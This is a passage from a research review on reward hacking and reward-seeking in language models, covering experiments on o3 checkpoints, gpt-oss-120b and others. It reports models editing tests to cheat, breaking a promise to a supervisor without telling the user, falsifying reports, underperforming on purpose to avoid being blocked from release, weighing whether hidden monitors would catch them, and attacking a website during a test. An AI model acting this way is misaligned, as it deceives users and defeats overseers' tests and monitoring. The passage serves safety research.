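Two other studies found that learning to exploit some loopholes helped models with quite different ones. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games, including one where a model graded its own answers under occasional audits and another where it could alter its score. Learning one exploit generally helped models succeed at others or discover them faster. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to find loopholes in historical regulations.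 The best of them then found more loopholes in invented regulations than models trained directly on those regulations, by over 15 percentage points. Finding gaps between a rule's wording and its purpose appears to be a transferable skill, which requires understanding written rules but not necessarily the person or program enforcing them.

### A changed self-image

A model rewarded for cheating might come to act like the sort of character who cheats. Some experiments have found that models trained to exploit coding tasks later behave badly in unrelated conversations, a pattern researchers call "emergent misalignment". Acting like such a character would explain this more naturally than modeling the evaluator, since those conversations offer nothing to exploit.

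Cheating can spread without other misbehavior. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated widely but showed almost no misbehavior in conversations or sabotage tests. This held even when a training prompt called cheating "terrible and evil", which was meant to make the models see themselves as bad when they cheated anyway.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to change the self-image directly by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI, then letting it learn to cheat on 103 coding problems. The documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment. This counts somewhat against the self-image explanation, but the documents may have changed only what the model could recite about cheating.

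### Learning to predict a test

The best evidence that ordinary reward can produce something like a model of the evaluator comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang's *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and scored its solutions with an incomplete test suite, which had three weaknesses that the model was left to discover. They then showed versions of the model saved at intervals during training a fixed set of solutions, and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong one could pass.

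The model learned to judge correctness at about step 27 of training, to predict the tests at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164. Some versions rarely cheated but already did well on questions that tested these abilities, and 20 training steps later the model was cheating in 37% of attempts.

At step 180, when the model was cheating in about 40% of attempts, the researchers copied it and changed the copies' rewards. In three copies, they closed two of the weaknesses. Within 60 steps, 85% to 91% of each copy's cheating exploited the remaining weakness, and each copy had become better at explaining that weakness 12 to 17 steps before its behavior changed. They trained another copy with accurate tests, and its cheating fell to 3%. That copy could still explain how to exploit the old tests, and when the researchers restored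 them, sustained cheating returned in only 22 steps.

Since the model was already cheating often at step 180, the copies may have only switched between tricks they knew as some stopped earning reward. The internal evidence is harder to explain this way. Classifiers trained to detect these abilities in the network's activity also worked on kinds of exploit left out of their training. When the researchers removed the corresponding activity, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a test suite fell only from 61% to 59%. The model therefore probably used its predictions about the tests as well as representing them. But removing the activity also reduced solutions that passed the tests and partly solved the problem, so it affected more than cheating.

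Such predictions amount to a simple model of an evaluator, because they track what the tests check and reward. Højmark and colleagues change what an AI model believes about its grader to examine more directly whether its behavior depends on a model of the evaluator.

### Flaws in the environment and flaws in judgment

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two sources of reward hacking, though it calls the boundary between them fuzzy. The reward signal may give credit for the wrong thing, or the environment may leave a way around the task even though the scoring is reasonable. A test suite that checks too little is a flaw in the scoring, while one that the model can edit is a flaw in the environment. The model needs to know about programs and files to exploit either flaw, but to exploit a human reader it needs to know what that reader notices and believes.

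A policy can also exploit what a checklist leaves out by reading or guessing the checklist, even if the grader makes no mistakes and has no biases of its own. Even with the stronger grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

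The coding experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about human judgment. They show that a disposition to exploit scoring can spread, usually to similar tasks, and that a model can learn to predict a fixed test. The experiments with flawed judges are more relevant, but the judges were language models, and Yue and Vance's mostly doubted facts. The planted preferences for tone and self-praise are more like human tastes, but each run used only one, so it couldn't show whether one bias carries over to another. Marks and colleagues invented the biases they used, and some, such as chocolate in every recipe, are nothing like what people want.

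None of these experiments rewarded a model for exploiting some biases of real people and then tested whether it exploited others. Carry-over could well be higher in such an experiment, because a pretrained model wouldn't need special documents to learn about the held-out biases. But high carry-over would be hard to interpret if one broad cue, such as confidence, pleased most raters. A clearer test would use judges whose tastes conflict. For example, a model could be trained with raters who like firm claims and then asked to write for an expert it has reason to think dislikes such claims.

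## Does behavior follow beliefs about the grader, and does training strengthen this?

A policy that aims at approval should change its behavior when it learns that the evaluator favors something else. A policy acting out of habit, or one trying to do the intended task, should not. Training seldom reveals which kind of policy a model has, because all three can earn the same reward as long as the evaluator approves of good work. Adding new kinds of tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the evaluator on those tasks too will still earn full reward.

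Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research got around this in July 2026 by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards cause its behavior. The grader can be whatever scores the model in training or evaluation, or a monitor that watches it after release. Earlier writers mostly used "reward-seeking" only for reward in training. A model's degree of reward-seeking can vary with the task, so a measurement applies only to the tasks tested.

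### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had done with their list of reward-model biases. Writing a belief in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or take it for a test. For each belief, they used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (word fragments), such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described what somebody rewards or prefers but never how AI models respond, so the model had no behavior to copy.

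The first beliefs concerned harmless points of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be aiming at the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions.

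To rule out such inferences, the researchers gave each model two parties who disagree. In one copy of the model, the documents have the grader prefer comprehensions and a rival prefer loops. In the other copy, the preferences are swapped. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of answers with comprehensions in the first and second copies, then

grader gap = R₁ − R₂.

A model that follows the grader might use comprehensions in 70% of answers in the first copy and 40% in the second, a gap of +30 points. The gap would be −30 if the model followed the rival instead, and zero if it ignored both. The rivals were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European regulation that models had little reason to follow.

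A 10-point gap means more when a rate is near 0% or 100% and has little room to move. The researchers therefore usually report the difference between the log-odds of R₁ and R₂, which accounts for this.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, every comparison favored the party the model had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other coding tests, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader, though less than the original model had. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. It may also mean that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at ranking the parties a model favors.

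### The broken promise

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, during part of that training. The checkpoints in this experiment had received no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used.

In the promise test, the model has a coding task that it can finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get access, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and report failure, or break it and finish the work. The invented documents for this test cover situations in which a rule blocks a task. In one set, the grader rewards finishing at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

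| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so its margin of error is 3 to 6 points. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two checkpoints.

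The late checkpoint had often broken its promise even before it learned from any documents, and 87% is close to that original rate. So believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make the model less honest than before, while the opposite belief made it much more honest. In the 87% condition, the documents said that the leadership strictly demanded honesty, but the model mostly ignored this. It nearly always complied when the grader was the one that wanted honesty.

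In one attempt, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it gave up, so it should make the promise and break it. It did so without telling the user.

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader had a small effect on the early checkpoint's behavior and a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

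### Fourteen coding tests

Both honesty tests cover only disagreements between the grader and the leadership, so they can't rule out that the late checkpoint responds more strongly to any authority it has read about. The experiments on coding style can rule this out, because they also include disagreements between other parties. For each of four o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, covering three points of style, six pairs of parties and both directions of disagreement. They then measured the style of the code each copy wrote in 14 tests, with about 300 answers per copy in each test.

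Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. In pairs without a grader, the gap between the two parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. For pairs without a grader, the gap is measured in favor of the party named first.

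| Pair | Average of 14 tests | Short Python tasks | Coding with an ethical dilemma | Longer coding exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 0.658 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.806 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.598 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.172 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 | 0.430 | 0.485 | 0.742 |
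| Leadership and European law | 0.835 | 0.092 | 0.527 | 0.820 |

These figures measure confidence that a rise occurred, not its size, so a small change, such as the one between users and European law, can still reach 0.980. The growth was clear on the short tasks and in the promise test but doubtful on the longer exercises. The other ten tests set coding tasks in situations such as a chance to disable a monitor, and 20 of their 30 comparisons with the grader had a probability above 0.95.

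The probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for random variation between training runs, since the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. Those five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully separate runs would probably vary more.

These results are hard to explain if the policy consists only of narrow habits. After training on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks, for example, the models used more of them, even though no reward followed the document training. That training would not have changed a stored rule such as "use double quotes". The models must have had a more general tendency to do what they believe graders reward, and on most of these tests that tendency grew during o3's training.

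### A model trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and their unmodified originals the same documents as before, then collected about 1,000 answers to the short Python tasks from each resulting copy.

| Model | Average grader gap before training to cheat | After |
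|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The figures are averages over the three rivals for the choice between comprehensions and loops. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so a narrow trick for passing tests would not explain why these models became more willing to adopt the grader's preference for how to write lists. Redwood Research also had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b internalized its training more than Kimi K2.5 did.

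Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models to cheat and concluded that the models had learned a wide range of tricks but only a slight preference for using them. Both findings can be right, because a model may give great weight to a grader's known wishes and still be poor at working out what an unfamiliar grader will miss. The documents state the grader's preference, so the gap measures only the model's willingness to follow it.

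Document training may also change more than a model's beliefs. Afterwards, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of attempts at a cheatable task, no more often than the original model. It still made an impossible test pass in 39% of attempts, against 16% for the original, mostly by writing a special case into its solution. The model still tended to cheat, but the researchers tested altered copies and drew conclusions about the models those copies came from.

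### What models write about being scored

Models that reason in writing before they answer provide a second kind of evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They define "metagaming" as a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a character's next move.

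Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests between an early and a late checkpoint, according to earlier work by Schoen and others (2025). The training between these checkpoints contained no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability, these remarks stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, such as speculation about hidden tests, rose on both kinds of test.

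Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming grew steadily in the test about falsified reports while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. A better ability to recognize tests doesn't explain it either. When researchers asked the model outright whether a conversation was a test, it did not get significantly better at telling over this period, which suggests that it had become more inclined to raise the subject.

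The model's reasoning about evaluation also depended on what its score would lead to. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its talk about evaluation then increased significantly over training. When the researchers changed the rule so that scoring *below* the threshold would prevent release, the increase disappeared. If this talk were only a verbal habit, it would probably have increased under both rules.

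Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, or act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no consistent link between metagaming and bad behavior. In a test where a model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

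They also report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in o3's training environments over this period. So if reasoning about the grader spread because it earned more reward, the extra reward must have come mostly from legitimate uses, such as guessing what a hidden test would check and writing code that handles it. Alternatively, the reasoning may have earned little extra reward and spread as a side effect of other changes.

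Some models openly act on such thoughts. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported its findings on OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside website during a test. It found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

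Further training reduced metagaming in o3's written reasoning in two tests and increased it in a third. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell between the late checkpoint and the released model, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with falsified reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test where a high score would prevent release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The drop in the second test may mean that the model now behaves well for good reasons, or that it has stopped writing about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet distinguish between these explanations.

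Such reasoning seems to be very rare in ordinary use. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The demand-characteristics account predicts this pattern of low rates in ordinary use and high rates in tests.

### Evidence from inside the network

If models can keep such thoughts out of their writing, researchers also need to look at their internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader,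 the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell.

This is direct evidence that a representation of a grader can help a model earn reward. But Anthropic's report on Fable 5 describes most of the effects as superficial. Suppressing grader awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and did not seriously increase misbehavior. Most of the time, the awareness looked like a passive belief that somebody would grade the work. The representations were also less active in ordinary use than in training. Anthropic could change some of the same coding habits by making the training environments more like real use, even though this reduced grader awareness only modestly, so those habits must have other causes too.

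### Objections and replies

The documents talk a lot about honesty, which could affect the promise test. Training on either set made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the text about honesty and promises was the cause. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. It is less of a problem for the gap between the two copies of a model, since both were trained on text about honesty and should be pushed toward it to a similar degree.

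The late checkpoint may also be better at remembering the documents while it works. When asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the late one mentioned them more often during coding. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly and confused none. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each rival. In the ten tests built around alignment dilemmas, however, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison rests on few and perhaps unusual cases. The argument about reward also predicts that the model will think of the grader more readily, so better recall is only partly an alternative explanation.

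Another possibility is that a grader is a more natural source of rules about code than a company's leadership, and that a model may make this association more strongly as it gets better at programming. The researchers suggest a good test of this, setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but had not run it. They point out that the gap also grew in tests about dilemmas unrelated to routine programming. Those tests still measured code style, though, so they don't fully rule out this explanation.

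Pretraining may explain part of this behavior, since it had already taught the models about tests and graders. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, and the early o3 checkpoint already responded somewhat to beliefs about its grader. But pretraining ended before the first o3 checkpoint, so it can't by itself explain why the gap then grew. The most natural reading is that pretraining supplied the idea and reinforcement learning made the models more likely to act on it.

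With the beliefs in the prompt instead, both o3 checkpoints favored the grader's preferences, but the gap did not consistently grow with training. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap against both users and leadership. When they appeared in the user's message, the results were mixed. Of five other prompt-based tests, two favored the early checkpoint, two favored the later one, and one was tied. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, adding one short prefix that hinted at a hidden test turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

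Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint reasons so much about the test that its answers no longer reveal its leanings. They also found that it follows instructions less well in general, which would shrink its gap whatever it cared about. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers dismiss the prompt results partly because they had expected reward-seeking to rise. They acknowledge that the signals in prompts and written reasoning fit either a growing tendency hidden by metagaming or no growth. The evidence for growth therefore depends heavily on the document method and on the assumption that models believe the documents. A scan of about 80,000 answers found only one in which a model considered that the information might be fake, but the scan could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

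Some critics reject the idea of metagaming. They argue that a language model always has to infer what a text is for, because it receives no separate explanation of what the author intended. Suppose two people write the same request for a program. One expects the model to think only about the program, while the other also wants it to consider how the program will be assessed, as part of doing a good job. Thinking about assessment counts as metagaming only in the first case, and the model can't tell which case it is in without thinking about the author. On this view, reasoning about a test is ordinary inference from context, and an artificial-looking prompt encourages it.

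This is a fair criticism of the definition, and it explains why counting remarks about graders can't by itself show that a model has the wrong aim. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept part of it, since they regard metagaming as widely useful and not harmful in itself. But in some of their examples, a model considers whether an unmentioned monitor or hidden test would catch it breaking a rule, which goes well beyond working out what the user wants. The criticism has less force against the promise test. However much the late checkpoint inferred about its situation, it could still have sided with the leadership, but it mostly sided with the grader.

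### More training is not the same as more variety

The o3 results come from a single training run of one family of models. Reward-seeking probably increased during that run, but the results don't show which feature of the run was responsible, because the model received more reward, became more capable and worked through more tasks at the same time. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning because tracking the grader works in many environments, but they did not vary the number of environments separately.

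A direct test would vary the number of kinds of task while holding the amount of training fixed. Researchers could spread 10,000 updates over 10 kinds of coding and writing task in one run and over 1,000 kinds in another, then give copies of both models the same contrasting documents and compare the grader gaps. Meinke's model predicts that variety favors reasoning about the grader when such reasoning transfers better than ordinary skill. If it does, the second run should produce the larger gap. A third run with 1,000 kinds of task and very accurate graders would help separate the effect of variety from that of exploitable mistakes. If the gap grew there as well, the general usefulness of knowing what a grader rewards would explain it better than the reward for exploiting the grader's errors.

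The grader in the documents was also an automatic code scorer with a simple preference that the model only had to remember, which is easier than predicting a human reader's reactions. The comparison between users and leadership provides no evidence that o3's training made the model more attentive to people's wishes in general, since the estimated probability of a shift toward users was only 0.623. But the users in those documents were not scoring anything. Documents about human raters who disagree with the people the model is supposed to help would test the original question more directly.
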